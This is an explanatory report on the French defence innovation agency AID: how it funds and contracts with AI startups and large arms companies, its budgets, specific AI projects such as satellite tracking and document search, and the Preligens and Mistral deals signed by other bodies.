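# The French defence innovation agency's work with AI startups and large arms companies

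## What is the Agence de l'innovation de défense, and how does it pay companies?

The Agence de l'innovation de défense (AID) is the part of the French armed forces ministry that funds and tests new military technology. It commits roughly €1 billion a year to recipients ranging from doctoral students to the electronics group Thales. AID pays for research, prototypes and trials, while the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), France's military procurement directorate, buys equipment in quantity. The head of the DGA also oversees AID. Since May 2024, a third body, the Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD), has steered the ministry's work on artificial intelligence. Public accounts often credit one of these bodies with another's contract, an easy mistake because the DGA's buyers award contracts for all three.

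### Origins and legal status

Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, announced the agency on 16 March 2018. She wanted one body to bring together all the ministry's innovation teams and support schemes. She expected the research and innovation budget to grow from €730 million a year to €1 billion by 2022, according to a press report on sdquebec.ca (2018). In a written answer that the Assemblée nationale published that year, the ministry linked the agency to the forces' future technological superiority and promised that it would be attached to the DGA but governed collegially. AID opened on 1 September 2018. Its first director, Emmanuel Chiva, was an entrepreneur in digital simulation, which suited an agency meant to adopt technology from civilian firms.

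Much of what AID runs predates the agency. The Direction générale de l'armement (DGA) and the Agence nationale de la recherche (ANR), France's research funding agency, set up the ASTRID grants for defence-related research in 2010, according to ANR's 2026 slide deck for applicants, *Appels à projets financés par le Ministère des Armées*. RAPID, the subsidy scheme for technologies with both civilian and military uses, is also older than AID. A DGA decision (2018) put AID's director in charge of the budget unit for "dual" research, meaning research with both kinds of use. The DGA's *Instruction n° 13167/ARM/DGA/AID* (2021) set out how AID is organised and repealed the 2015 text organising the DGA's research and technology service. AID probably absorbed most of that service's work.

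AID is a *service à compétence nationale*, a ministry service with a nationwide remit and no legal personality, so it cannot sign contracts in its own name. The head of the cell that buys for AID, which belongs to the DGA's purchasing service, signs them. A decision by the Agence de l'innovation de défense (2019) makes its staff answer to the head of the purchasing service whenever they work on contracts which that service awards. When a company announces a contract "with AID", this usually means that AID chose and financed the project and a DGA buyer awarded the contract on behalf of the state.

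### Four kinds of project

AID sorts its work into four project types and tracks much of it on the technology readiness level (TRL) scale. Level 1 means that a principle has been observed, level 4 that a component works in the laboratory, level 6 that the technology has been demonstrated in realistic conditions, and level 9 that the system has been proven in service.

Defence technology projects mature the technologies that future weapon systems will need. They start from a military requirement that the ministry has planned for, so a company generally joins by winning the work rather than by proposing an idea. The AID managers who run them work in the DGA's programme teams. Large companies lead many of these projects, but small ones also take part. Geoflex, a satellite-positioning firm, holds one on jam-resistant navigation. In 2024 these projects passed 47 technology readiness level (TRL)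 milestones, at levels between 2 and 7, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Bilan d'activités 2024*.

Acceleration projects, by contrast, start with a product or idea that already exists in the civilian market, and AID pays to adapt it or try it out. This is the natural route for a startup. Companies submitted 286 of the 328 proposals that AID received in 2024, and the rest came from academics and from the ministry's own laboratories and departments.

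Only civilian and military employees of the ministry or the Gendarmerie can propose participatory projects. AID pays a little over €80,000 on average for a prototype. In one project, a petty officer with the naval firefighters at Brest designed a device that inflates fire hoses with air so that submarine crews can rehearse without water.

Research projects go to universities, research institutes, engineering schools and certain companies. They cost about €40 million a year, part of which pays for doctoral theses.

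In 2024, AID approved 147 research projects out of 384 proposals and 120 acceleration projects out of 328. Both rates are a little under 40 per cent, which is high for competitive research funding, although some of the approvals may be for proposals submitted in 2023.

### The route for a startup

Companies approach AID through the *guichet unique*, or single entry point, an online portal staffed by a small team. A company first registers and describes its activities and expertise. It can then submit a product or project and book a telephone interview. Technical experts and representatives of potential users hear the idea on the call and judge whether the ministry has a use for it. The team can ask for opinions from inside and outside AID, and a selection committee decides. More than 500 companies registered through the portal in 2024, and it received 235 projects.

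AID also has a detection team that looks for startups. In 2025 the team identified more than 590 of possible interest and interviewed 91 of them, according to *Ouverture*, the French defence website Theatrum Belli's summary of the agency's 2025 activity report.

If the idea interests the ministry, AID proposes a form of support. These are the main ones open to companies, with the terms that ANR and the ministry give:

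| Route | Who can apply | TRL | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTRID grant | A consortium with at least one French laboratory; companies may join | 1 to 4 | Up to €400,000 per project |
| ASTRID maturation grant | A laboratory and a company together, following up earlier defence-funded research | 3–4 to 5–6 | Up to €800,000 per project |
| RAPID subsidy | Companies with fewer than 2,000 employees, with or without partners | 3 to 7 | 25 to 80 per cent of eligible costs; about €750,000 on average |
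| Innovation contract | Companies | No set range | €10–15 million a year for all contracts |

RAPID is a subsidy, so the state doesn't buy anything. It refunds part of a company's development costs, within European rules on state aid. Even at the top rate of 80%, a startup with a €1 million project needs €200,000 from elsewhere. Companies can apply all year. In 2024 the team examined about 80 applications and selected more than 30, for a little over €24 million, well below the €35 million a year given in ANR's slides. Some large groups take part as partners.

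The state uses innovation contracts to pay for defined pieces of work, which may test something its scouts have found or address a problem the forces have raised. A committee considers these contracts every two weeks, which is fast for defence procurement. In K-Trace, an acceleration project from 2024, the satellite company Kinéis is developing a compact locator beacon for special forces.

AID can also start with a trial by the forces, whether or not much money is involved. For example, it bought two four-legged Vision 60 robots from the American firm Ghost Robotics simply so that the army, navy, air force and the Gendarmerie's intervention unit could find out how useful they were and for what.

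None of this funding obliges anyone to buy the finished product. Before a purchase, the project has to go through what AID calls scaling up. One condition is that a military staff or a ministry directorate states in writing how many units it needs. Fifteen projects reached this stage in 2024.

### Contracts that run past the prototype

A development contract normally ends with a prototype, and the ministry then has to arrange a separate purchase. The gap between the two can be long enough to put a small company out of business. One way to close it is an innovation partnership, a public contract that covers both development and later purchase, so the buyer does not have to start a new competition once the product works. AID launched several in 2025, including KALI, which adapts body armour for women, and DANAE, which concerns armed surface drones for the navy.

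A framework agreement instead fixes the terms and usually a spending ceiling, and the ministry places orders under it afterwards, so the ceiling is a poor guide to what a company has earned. AID's examples include TOUTATIS and DROIDE. Under TOUTATIS, the startup U-Space and the missile maker MBDA are preparing a demonstration with two satellites in low orbit. DROIDE should produce an armed ground robot for demonstration from 2027.

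### Where the money goes

AID committed €986.3 million in 2024 and paid out €919.6 million. A commitment is money the state has bound itself to spend, which it may pay out over several years. In 2025 commitments rose to €1.173 billion, according to Theatrum Belli's summary of the AID report. The site's *DGA bilan d'activités 2025* (2026), which summarises the DGA's report, gives "more than €1.2 billion" for the same year; the DGA may have rounded up or counted slightly differently.

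| Field | 2024 (€ million) | 2025 (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear deterrence | 330 | 305.4 |
| Aircraft and missiles | 109 | 243.7 |
| Research and scouting for innovation | 117 | 138.5 |
| Information and intelligence | 121 | 112.5 |
| Land, health and protection against chemical, biological and nuclear agents | 94 | 87.7 |
| Cross-cutting technologies, naval and space combined | 216 | 285.3 |

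Deterrence takes the largest share in both years, and aircraft and missiles account for most of the growth from the first to the second. According to ANR's figures, the schemes built for small companies, RAPID and the innovation contracts, together come to €45–50 million a year, or 4 to 5 per cent of what AID commits. Startups also win money elsewhere in the budget, so their true share is higher. Most of AID's money still goes to planned military technology, although its public image rests on startups and hackathons.

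AID publishes no total for its AI spending. Neither year's breakdown lists AI separately, and AI projects are spread across several fields. In 2025 they included simulated crowd behaviour for training gendarmes and software that recognises a target it has seen before. One of the few sums labelled as AI is the €1.48 million that a 2021 ASTRID call gave to five projects. The much larger figure sometimes quoted, about €2 billion up to 2030, is for the whole ministry's AI strategy, not AID's spending.

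The wider budget is growing. The military programming law for 2024–2030 sets aside €10 billion for innovation, according to a Ministère des Armées booklet for its 2025 innovation forum. The Sénat put innovation payments in the 2026 budget at €1.4 billion, up €127 million, and expected the larger increase only from 2027.

### The Fonds innovation défense

AID is also linked to a venture capital fund, the Fonds innovation défense, which buys shares in young companies. Bpifrance, the public investment bank, runs the fund. It reached €320 million at the end of 2025, after the Caisse des Dépôts, BNP Paribas, Allianz France and MBDA joined as new investors. The Caisse des Dépôts is a public financial institution, though Theatrum Belli describes all four as private. MBDA is a large arms company, and some of the startups the fund invests in could become its suppliers or rivals.

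The fund invests alongside others, so the size of a funding round is a poor guide to the fund's own stake. It took part in a €15 million round for the antenna maker Greenerwave in January 2024 and, in 2025, made new investments in Cailabs and the chip designer NanoXplore. Greenerwave also received a RAPID subsidy for a satellite ground antenna, which it tested successfully at a DGA centre. The state can therefore own shares in a company and subsidise it before becoming its customer.

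Raising money evidently remains difficult for small firms and startups. In October 2026, La Lettre's *Financement de l'innovation de défense* (2026) reported that AID had hired the consultancy Roland Berger to look for ways to make it easier.

### Who does what: AID, the DGA and AMIAD

In its first years, AID also coordinated the ministry's work on AI. It housed a cell for that purpose from July 2019, according to the Ministère des Armées' *MINI DrOID*, and the head of the cell represented the ministry in the national AI strategy. This changed in 2024, when the armed forces minister, Sébastien Lecornu (2024), announced a dedicated AI agency in *Ordre du jour* and compared it to the atomic energy commission that de Gaulle founded in 1945. The new agency, AMIAD, was created on 1 May.

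AMIAD reports to the minister, whereas AID comes under the head of the DGA. Under AMIAD's *Instruction relative à l'organisation et au fonctionnement de l'agence ministérielle* (2024), its director is the ministry's technical authority on defence AI and can sign defence contracts, while the DGA awards other contracts on AMIAD's behalf. AMIAD also writes software itself. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées* (2025), its director, Bertrand Rondepierre, told members of parliament in January 2025 that the agency sometimes builds, commissions or works jointly with a partner, and that the ministry had spent decades outsourcing such skills.

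AID still has a role in AI, though a smaller one. It helps fund research and theses whose direction AMIAD sets, and the two agencies coordinate on proposals from researchers and innovative companies. A startup with an AI product may therefore apply through AID's portal and then deal mainly with AMIAD. By October 2026, AMIAD was the body explaining military AI to the press. In *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*, Thierry (2026) interviewed its technical deputy director about projects such as the Arcadia command system and the Pendragon robotic unit.

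The DGA still manages the big programmes. Rondepierre said that the ministry had chosen not to transfer all of its AI money to AMIAD, and that many programmes, including the planned combat drone, remained under DGA management. The DGA also sets the terms on which new software can be added to an aircraft or ship built by a large company. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (November 2026) reported that the DGA was reviewing its contract clauses to require open architectures, so that military systems can use AI from startups and from AMIAD.

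## Which AI startups has the state backed, and which body signed the contracts?

AID has paid many small companies to develop AI for the armed forces, usually through modest subsidies and trials. Other bodies handled the ministry's two most prominent deals with French AI startups. The DGA awarded Preligens a contract worth up to €240 million for software that analyses satellite images, and AMIAD steers a framework agreement with Mistral AI, which makes large language models.

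### What AID pays, and who handles the paperwork

AID rarely publishes what a single project costs, so the scale has to be estimated from its totals. In 2022 companies submitted almost 160 projects through the single entry point, and about 38% of them received a total of some €45 million, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Bilan d'activités 2022*. That is an average of roughly €740,000 per funded project, about the same as the average RAPID subsidy. These figures cover every kind of technology, so they are only a rough guide to what an AI startup receives. In 2023 the number of projects rose to more than 270, but AID's support for unsolicited proposals was only about €30 million, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Bilan d'activités 2023*.

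A DGA buyer signs AID's purchase contracts, but AID handles RAPID agreements itself, so a startup with a RAPID subsidy has its agreement with AID. AID took over these agreements from another government office in January 2021. That year it recommitted the money for 566 existing agreements and issued 124 new ones, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Bilan d'activités 2021*.

### Software that watches satellites

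AID has supported several AI projects for detecting unusual behaviour in orbit. A satellite that changes course may be approaching another to inspect or interfere with it, and there are too many objects in orbit for analysts to track each by hand. In November 2021 the ministry's AI coordination cell, then part of AID, asked for proposals on analysing trajectories. The DGA and the French Space Command helped prepare the call, and four AI projects received support.

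Two of the projects, DASTRA and DETRAJ, went to a consortium of Artelys, Share My Space, Telespazio and Thales. DASTRA looks for anomalies in a satellite's path, such as an unusual manoeuvre. DETRAJ identifies the satellite's type of thruster from its path. The Ministère des Armées reports an accuracy of more than 95% for every type studied. It does not say whether the test trajectories were real or simulated, which matters because real tracking data has gaps and errors.

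The AI company Delfox used a RAPID subsidy to work on similar problems in partnership with the rocket maker ArianeGroup and the satellite propulsion company Exotrail. Its deep-learning models (software that learns patterns from many examples) fill in missing stretches of a trajectory, flag abnormal behaviour and identify a satellite by how it moves. Delfox put these functions on an online platform that combines simulated and real data.

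The obvious customer for this work is ARES, the DGA's programme for protecting French satellites and acting in space. AID expected the projects from its 2021 call to contribute directly to it. In 2024, the Ministère des Armées published results for Delfox that describe a working platform but mention no order.

Exotrail has received state support through a software project, an investment and a subsidised project, each backed by a different body. In 2021 the Space Command's innovation laboratory was working with the company on EXOOPS DEFENSE, a simulation tool for detecting and analysing satellite manoeuvres. In February 2023 the Fonds innovation défense took part in Exotrail's €54 million funding round. Exotrail was also a partner in Delfox's subsidised project.

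### Speech, documents and disinformation

AID's work on speech has a longer public record than most of its AI projects. It runs TILADI, a defence technology project in which the speech-technology company Vocapia Research and Airbus Defence and Space adapt civilian software to military recordings, which are often noisy and full of strong accents or dialects. By 2021 the companies had delivered a component that could identify which of more than 120 languages a person was speaking, while transcription and keyword search were still under study. In 2023 users received a demonstrator that ran on a laptop, so it could be used without a connection to a large computer.

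Storyzy used a RAPID subsidy for CAMPAIGN, a project with the defence and security arm of Inria, the national computer science institute. The software analyses influence campaigns. It maps communities of accounts or other actors to see which are acting together, processes poor-quality audio, and tries to estimate a campaign's effect. Estimating the effect is probably the hardest task, because a message can spread widely without changing anyone's mind. The companies and researchers built modules for analysis and display, but the Ministère des Armées gives no measure of how well they work.

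KEOS got closer to everyday use. It began with a challenge that AID's innovation laboratory organised with the joint operations command's laboratory to help headquarters staff plan and run operations by searching their own documents in new ways. A consortium of four companies, Impact, Golem.ai, Masagroup and Magellium, built the tool with symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit concepts and rules instead of learning from examples. Part of its appeal for a military staff is that people can usually trace how the software reached an answer.

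The French forces in Guiana were the first to use KEOS. By the time the Ministère des Armées published its report for 2021, it was preparing a second deployment, at the centre in Paris that plans and conducts France's military operations. The committee that decides on scaling up had also agreed to support the tool long term by bringing it under the main contract for the armed forces' information system. The four companies would then depend on whoever held that contract.

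The large companies Atos, Thales and Sopra developed ARTEMIS.IA, the ministry's big-data platform, as a defence technology project. The ministry approved the first production version in April 2022. Startups may still supply individual tools for a platform like this, but the tools have to fit into a system that others designed.

### Robots, sonar and maps

Some of AID's AI projects have produced encouraging results but are not yet proven in the field. In SERBERE, a RAPID project, MASA Group and KNDS's robotics business are trying to get a group of robots to guard an area. The robots have to analyse their surroundings, share the work between different types of machine and explain their decisions. They did well in simulation, but the trial on real ground was still to come when the Ministère des Armées reported on the project in 2024. The gap between simulation and real ground is large for robots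 because mud, poor radio links and unexpected obstacles are hard to simulate.

Semantic TS, which works on sonar data, received a RAPID subsidy for the ADELE 2020 project. Its software divides the seabed into types of terrain, which makes objects on it easier to pick out, and then looks for changes. The navy could use this to find mines or prepare a landing, and civilian scientists could use it to monitor marine ecosystems. The project ended with a proof of concept, which showed that the method was feasible.

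LuxCarta's project, CREAS MAP, has a more immediate commercial use. It turns satellite images into three-dimensional maps of any part of the world, for flight simulators and mapping software. The software has to give consistent results even though satellite images contain noise and differ in brightness and colour. The project is expected to make the maps cheaper and faster to produce.

AID's summaries of two of its more recent AI projects, REC-AUTO and PHENIX, do not name a company. REC-AUTO detects, identifies and classifies targets, and can recognise one it has already seen. PHENIX identifies electronic components from a photograph, which should help maintenance crews replace old or unmarked parts. Theatrum Belli lists both among AID's projects for 2025 but gives neither a supplier nor a sum, so its list does not show whether a startup or a large group is doing the work.

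### Help with data, publicity and capital

Access to military data can help an AI company as much as a subsidy. Software trained on civilian footage may perform badly on military vehicles filmed from a drone, and a startup can't collect such images itself. In 2022 AID helped the air force offer companies access to operational video. Five of the sixteen proposed projects were accepted, most of them from small or medium-sized companies. The air force signed agreements letting each successful applicant use the footage to develop software that detects, identifies or tracks objects.

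The Ministère des Armées expected something in return for data of this kind, such as labelled images or a chance to test the resulting software. This seems sensible, because labelling is slow and expensive, and the ministry can reuse the labelled images with other suppliers.

AID also runs competitions. With the cyber defence command, COMCYBER, it held a challenge on protecting AI systems from attack and presented the prizes on 30 April 2025, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Sécurisation de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). The winners were the company PRISM Eval and CEA-List, a public research institute. *PRISM Eval and CEA-List, Winners of the AI Security Challenge*, published by the French AI news site ActuIA, reports that PRISM Eval looks for ways an AI system's behaviour can drift from what its users intend. CEA-List protects image classifiers from data tampering. Experts from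 AMIAD and the DGA, both potential customers for a young company, attended the ceremony.

The Fonds innovation défense has also bought shares in AI companies. In October 2022 it invested in Outsight, which makes software for understanding three-dimensional scenes. In March 2023 it joined a €22 million funding round for XXII, a computer vision company. These investments do not show that the forces use either company's products.

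### Preligens: from Earthcube to Safran

Preligens is the clearest case of a French AI startup winning a large military contract. Arnaud Guérin and Renaud Allioux founded it in 2016 under the name Earthcube. Its software examines satellite images for intelligence analysts. It can find ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles at sites they are watching, and alert them to unusual movements. Analysts need this help because satellites, drones and aircraft now collect many more images than people have time to study.

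Preligens worked with the ministry from the start, according to ActuIA. In 2020 it changed its name and raised €20 million from investors including Definvest, a ministry fund that Bpifrance manages and that is separate from the Fonds innovation défense. The state was therefore a shareholder in Preligens before it won its largest contract.

In 2021 Preligens set up an experimental platform at the military intelligence directorate's training and image interpretation centre, as part of the TAIIA project. The platform used operational images from France's high-resolution CSO reconnaissance satellites. This was a much better test than a demonstration on commercial pictures, because the analysts could judge the software on the material they work with. The ministry then bought software and services from the company under a framework agreement called OURANOS.

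The big contract, TORNADE, followed in October 2022. The DGA agreed to license four tools from the Preligens catalogue over seven years. The tools make maps automatically from satellite images and detect objects in visible, infrared and radar images. Radar is useful because it works at night and through cloud, although its images are harder for people to read. The military intelligence directorate coordinates the users, who include the intelligence services of the army, navy and air force, along with special operations and cyber defence.

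ActuIA puts the value of TORNADE at around €240 million. Space Intel Report, a space industry trade publication, describes this as a maximum and says the DGA had committed only an unspecified part of it at the time. If the full amount were spent evenly over seven years, it would come to about €34 million a year, more than AID awarded in total in 2024 through RAPID, its best-known subsidy scheme for small companies.

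Published accounts of Preligens's TORNADE contract credit the DGA, the intelligence directorate and Definvest, and do not mention AID. They also do not identify who paid for the TAIIA trial. AID may have had some part in the trial, since trials of this sort fall within its remit, but this evidence does not justify listing TORNADE among the agency's successes.

Safran, the aircraft engine and defence electronics group, announced in June 2024 that it would buy Preligens in a deal that valued the business at €220 million. It completed the purchase in September and renamed the company Safran.AI. The price was below the €240 million ceiling of TORNADE alone, which suggests that neither buyer nor seller treated that sum as guaranteed income. The sale was between companies, but it meant that one of the ministry's prime contractors now owned a supplier that had been an independent startup.

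### Mistral AI and the ministry's own assistant

Mistral AI, by contrast, was already a well-known developer of language models for civilian customers when it signed a cooperation agreement with AMIAD in March 2025. On 16 December 2025 the ministry notified the company of a three-year framework agreement. In French public procurement, notification means that the buyer formally sends the supplier the signed contract, which normally takes effect from then.

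When the ministry announced the agreement in January 2026, it said that Mistral's models, software and services would be available to all the armed forces, all its directorates and services, and attached public bodies such as the aerospace research centre ONERA. The models run on French infrastructure. This matters because the ministry wants to use AI on sensitive documents, and sending them to a foreign company's servers would expose them to that company and perhaps to its government.

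AMIAD steers the agreement. The announcement described no role for AID and did not give the agreement's value. The long list of possible users is little indication of how many will place orders.

The ministry was testing language models by 2023 for drafting notes, answering personnel questions, writing code and searching intelligence documents. One result was GenIAI, a chatbot that the ministry gave its staff without waiting for Mistral. Staff can open it from their desks on the ministry's secure networks. It translates and summarises documents, transcribes speech, reads scanned text and generates images.

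GenIAI is the joint work of AMIAD, the defence staff, the DGA, the ministry's digital directorate and CEDIA, a centre for data and AI in the ministry's general administration. AID describes the project in its annual reports, so readers could easily mistake it for an AID project, but the Ministère des Armées does not credit AID with building it.

Use of the GenIAI assistant has grown quickly. In 2024 it had more than 56,000 users, 63% of them military personnel, and about 1.8 million requests. For 2025, Theatrum Belli reports 100,000 active users, more than 12.5 million requests and a satisfaction rate of 86.6%. If all those requests date from 2025, that is about 125 per active user, compared with just over 30 per user the year before. Users may not have been counted the same way in both years, but it seems clear that many people now use GenIAI regularly for ordinary work.

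It also changes what the ministry needs from a company like Mistral. CEDIA builds its tools entirely from open-source software, which it can run and modify without buying a licence for each user. A supplier therefore has to offer more than a general assistant, such as stronger models or help adapting them to military tasks. The ministry can combine the two approaches, since an in-house application can run on an outside company's model.

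The table sets the two large agreements beside some of the projects that AID supported.

| Company | Product | Signing body | Date | Ceiling value | AID's documented role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preligens | Satellite image analysis (TORNADE) | DGA | October 2022 | €240 million over seven years | None reported |
| Mistral AI | Language models, software and services | The ministry, with AMIAD steering | 16 December 2025 | Not announced | None reported |
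| Delfox and partners | Satellite tracking (DELF.SSA) | AID, through RAPID | Results published for 2024 | Not published | Subsidised development |
| Storyzy and Inria | Analysis of influence campaigns (CAMPAIGN) | AID, through RAPID | Results published for 2024 | Not published | Subsidised development |
| Impact, Golem.ai, Masagroup and Magellium | Document search for headquarters (KEOS) | Not stated | Scaling up supported in 2021 | Not published | Co-organised the original challenge and supported scaling up |

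## What do Thales, Dassault Aviation and Safran do with the agency?

AID pays Thales, Dassault Aviation and Safran to develop sonars, radars, ground robots, a laser weapon and a spaceplane. Only a few of these projects clearly involve AI. The AI partnerships that large arms companies announced in 2025 and early 2026 are mostly outside AID's work. The companies signed them with one another, with AMIAD or with the DGA.

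### Who receives the research money

All three companies are among the eight that received 70% of France's funding for "upstream studies" in defence research, and Thales alone received 27%, as Tiegna and Haye (2023) told parliament in *Les lois de programmation militaire et l'innovation*. The other five are Airbus, ArianeGroup, MBDA, the warship builder Naval Group and the land-weapons maker Nexter, now KNDS France.

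Upstream studies are the research and prototypes that come before a weapons programme. Most of the funding pays for research contracts with industry. The rest goes to grants, many of them for academic laboratories, and to the state's investment in Definvest, the fund that bought shares in Preligens. AID manages most of this funding. It does not cover equipment bought in quantity, so Thales's 27% is not its share of French arms orders.

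Tiegna and Haye took the figures from a March 2021 report by the Court of Auditors, which checks public spending, so the figures describe 2020 at the latest. They are also rough. Tiegna and Haye also give 70% as the share that goes on industrial research contracts of every kind, but smaller companies win some of those contracts, so the two figures can hardly both be exact for the same year.

AID has since given senators a breakdown by type of recipient, which Allizard and Jourda (2025) published in *Environnement et prospective de la politique de défense*.

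| Recipient | 2022 (€ million) | 2023 (€ million) | 2024 (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms, including the very smallest | 79 | 69 | 66 |
| Mid-sized companies | 63 | 94 | 70 |
| Public bodies | 158 | 138 | 123 |
| Others, including large companies and primes | 697 | 675 | 652 |

The 2024 column adds up to €911 million, close to the €919.6 million AID paid out that year, so the table probably covers nearly all of its spending. The "others" received 70% of the total in 2022, 69% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. This category is wider than the eight groups, so it is only loosely comparable with the Court's figure, but there is no sign that the large companies' share has shrunk. The breakdown does not name companies, so it can't be used to update Thales's 27%.

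Direct payments to small firms fell by about a sixth over the same two years, to 7.2% of the total. The Senate, by contrast, had voted for an amendment to the 2024–2030 military programming law meant to ensure that upstream credits benefited small and medium-sized firms in particular.

The way AID divides its budget explains much of this. Defence technology projects receive 88.7% of upstream funding, according to Allizard and Jourda, and the companies likely to build France's future aircraft, ships and vehicles are well placed to win this work.

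### How much reaches smaller companies

The French arms industry has nine prime contractors and 4,500 small and mid-sized companies, according to the government count in Theatrum Belli's *Financement de la BITD* (2026). Most of the smaller companies depend on the primes for defence work. More than 75% of the French defence market passes through a prime, so a small company's customer is often Thales or Safran rather than the ministry.

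Many smaller firms dislike the terms of their contracts with the primes. Theatrum Belli's *Réarmement* summarises a survey of 287 startups, small firms and mid-sized companies by the Comité Richelieu, a business association for innovative firms. Of those surveyed, 58.1% said that contracts favour the primes, and four in ten never receive an advance payment. Respondents also complained of pressure on prices, disputes over intellectual property and how little money reaches them from big programmes. Yet more than 60% described their relations with the primes as good or very good, especially in technical cooperation and research. Thales and Airbus helped back the survey, so it is hard to dismiss the complaints as a campaign against large companies.

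Tiegna and Haye found that some mid-sized companies feel out of place both in the DGA's very large projects and in AID's support for innovation, which at first went mainly to startups. The primes usually build their supplier networks from small firms.

The prime contractors do pass on some of their research money in some projects. Safran leads PESTO, an AID project to make printed circuits with finer tracks and buried components, but two specialist firms, ELVIA PCB and TECHCI, do the technological work. By 2024 they had produced tracks 50 micrometres wide for the first time. AID's table would normally list the money for a project like this as a payment to a large company.

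Nobody has published how much money the primes pass on to startups. Allizard and Jourda want the ministry to make the primes track it, which seems the obvious way to settle the argument. Even if the sums are large, a subcontract is worth less to a startup than its own contract, because the prime keeps the relationship with the military customer. AID is also preparing framework agreements, called OASIS, that would bring technology from startups and small firms into programmes already under development.

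### Thales: mines, radar and night vision

Thales and Mitsubishi of Japan are developing a system for finding sea mines, which is the closest to AI of Thales's recent projects with AID. It uses two sonars on an autonomous underwater drone. Thales's high-frequency sonar gives sharp images of objects on the seabed, while Mitsubishi's low-frequency sonar penetrates sediment better and can reveal buried mines. Software on the drone combines data from both sonars in real time, then detects possible mines and classifies them. Doing this on board helps because a submerged drone can send very little data back to its ship.

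The partners tested the system in Japan in 2024. The Ministère des Armées reports that the trials showed its value for mine warfare but gives neither a detection rate nor a number of false alarms. A navy needs both figures, since false alarms waste time and a missed mine may sink a ship. The ministry calls the software "automatic" and does not use the term AI, but modern software of this kind usually relies on machine learning, so the system probably uses some AI.

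Thales has done more explicit AI work for the ministry as a member of a consortium, on the DASTRA and DETRAJ satellite-tracking projects and the ARTEMIS.IA data platform. Several of its other projects concern sensors. One of these, RAPACE, is a radar that finds aircraft and drones by analysing radio signals already in the air. It transmits nothing, so an enemy can't locate it by its emissions. In its final trials in 2024, it combined detections from eight receivers spread over several thousand square kilometres.

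GORGONE, which ran from early 2021 to mid-2024, was meant to help a future anti-ship missile hit a precise point on its target. Thales built an antenna with several channels, pointed it at ships from the coast and used the recordings to develop the signal processing. This is advanced software, but the ministry does not present it as AI.

Thales also benefits from the part of AID that deals with startups. In late 2024, Thales delivered the first two prototypes of night-vision goggles with a field of view twice as wide as usual. They are for special forces, who need to wear them during parachute jumps. AID ran the work through its acceleration team, and the ministry thought it might order the first production goggles by the end of 2025.

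### Dassault Aviation: a spaceplane

Dassault Aviation builds the Rafale fighter. Its most prominent project with AID is Vortex, a reusable spaceplane for civil and military use. Vortex is not an AI project. AID wants to use it to test technologies for hypersonic flight, meaning flight at more than five times the speed of sound. Dassault Aviation's *2025 Annual Report* describes a series of vehicles, to be developed in stages, that would carry loads to and from orbit and serve as autonomous platforms for missions in space. The European Space Agency also backs Vortex, and the French ministry's 2026 research budget includes money for it.

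Dassault Aviation spent more than €1 billion on research and development in 2025, some of it on business jets. AID committed €1.173 billion across all its recipients that year. AID's support therefore probably matters most to the company for long-term, speculative work such as Vortex.

Some AID projects on Dassault aircraft are with other companies. In the DEDALE project, for example, Lacroix, a much smaller company than Dassault, developed decoys to protect the Rafale from heat-seeking missiles. Lacroix finished its ground tests in 2024, and the next step was to fire the decoys from the aircraft.

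Dassault's AI partner within the ministry is AMIAD. They began working together in June 2025, when Dassault was already preparing the F5 version of the Rafale, which will be able to operate with a combat drone.

### Safran: helicopters, lasers and ground robots

Safran's best-known military AI business is Preligens, which it bought. Safran works with AID mainly on equipment, and AI matters most in its ground robots.

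Safran worked with Thales, Airbus Helicopters, the Italian company Leonardo and others on MUSHER, a European project to let helicopters and drones operate together at long range. AID supported the work through a defence technology project called CODHE. The partners demonstrated the system in October 2024. France flew an H130 helicopter and a VSR700 drone from the Île du Levant, off its Mediterranean coast, while Italy flew a crewed and an uncrewed helicopter from the south of the country. A helicopter from one country took control of the other country's drone and its camera system by satellite link from 1,000 kilometres away.

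The demonstration was a notable result for communications and for cooperation between allies. It is weaker evidence of progress in AI, because it ended with a crew controlling a distant drone, and the ministry does not report how much the drone did by itself.

SYDERAL is a demonstrator for a powerful laser weapon. MBDA, Thales, Safran and the laser company CILAS hold the contract, which took effect in August 2025. They aim to be able to destroy drones, rockets and loitering munitions by about 2030. AID also lists a 50-kilowatt laser weapon among its 2025 launches, which is presumably SYDERAL.

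AID presents SYDERAL as one of its innovation projects, while Theatrum Belli's *En 2025, la DGA a franchi un cap historique* lists it among the DGA's main orders of the year, along with an aircraft carrier and a frigate. Both descriptions are defensible because a DGA buyer signs AID's purchase contracts. However, SYDERAL is still a demonstrator, not a weapon ordered for the forces. The state plans to pay €23 million for laser and other directed-energy demonstrators in 2026, the largest sum for any type of demonstrator on AID's list.

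Safran's work on ground robots began with FURIOUS. In 2018 the DGA awarded Safran and the small robotics firm Effidence a contract to prepare for combat units' use of robots, as Savage reported in *Safran wins contract for French robotics programme 'Furious'*. The two companies built three robots of different sizes to reconnoitre an area, explore buildings and carry equipment. After trials at the army's urban combat training centre in 2021, Safran won a further phase in 2022.

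Safran's robots use a good deal of AI. They build a three-dimensional picture of their surroundings with semantic segmentation, which labels each part of an image, for instance as road, wall or vegetation. They can follow a leader, pass through set points or repeat an earlier route. Making these functions work reliably in complex and changing surroundings is usually the hard part of ground robotics, and Army Recognition's *Safran wins new contract for French Army FURIOUS program* gives this as the aim of the 2022 phase.

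DROIDE continues this line of work. The DGA awarded the seven-year agreement to KNDS France and Safran Electronics & Defense on 30 December 2024, according to Army Recognition's *DGA Launches DROIDE Program to Accelerate Deployment of Ground Robots* (2025). AID counts it among its projects, and the state's 2026 research credits include €6 million in payments for an armed ground robot demonstrator. The agreement allows the two companies to bring in other firms with useful technology.

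The army does not expect quick results. General Pierre Schill, its chief of staff, told senators in November 2024 that ground robots were less mature than aerial drones and needed sustained investment, particularly in software. He singled out the difficulty of getting a robot to move by itself and of controlling its fire.

### AI agreements that do not name AID

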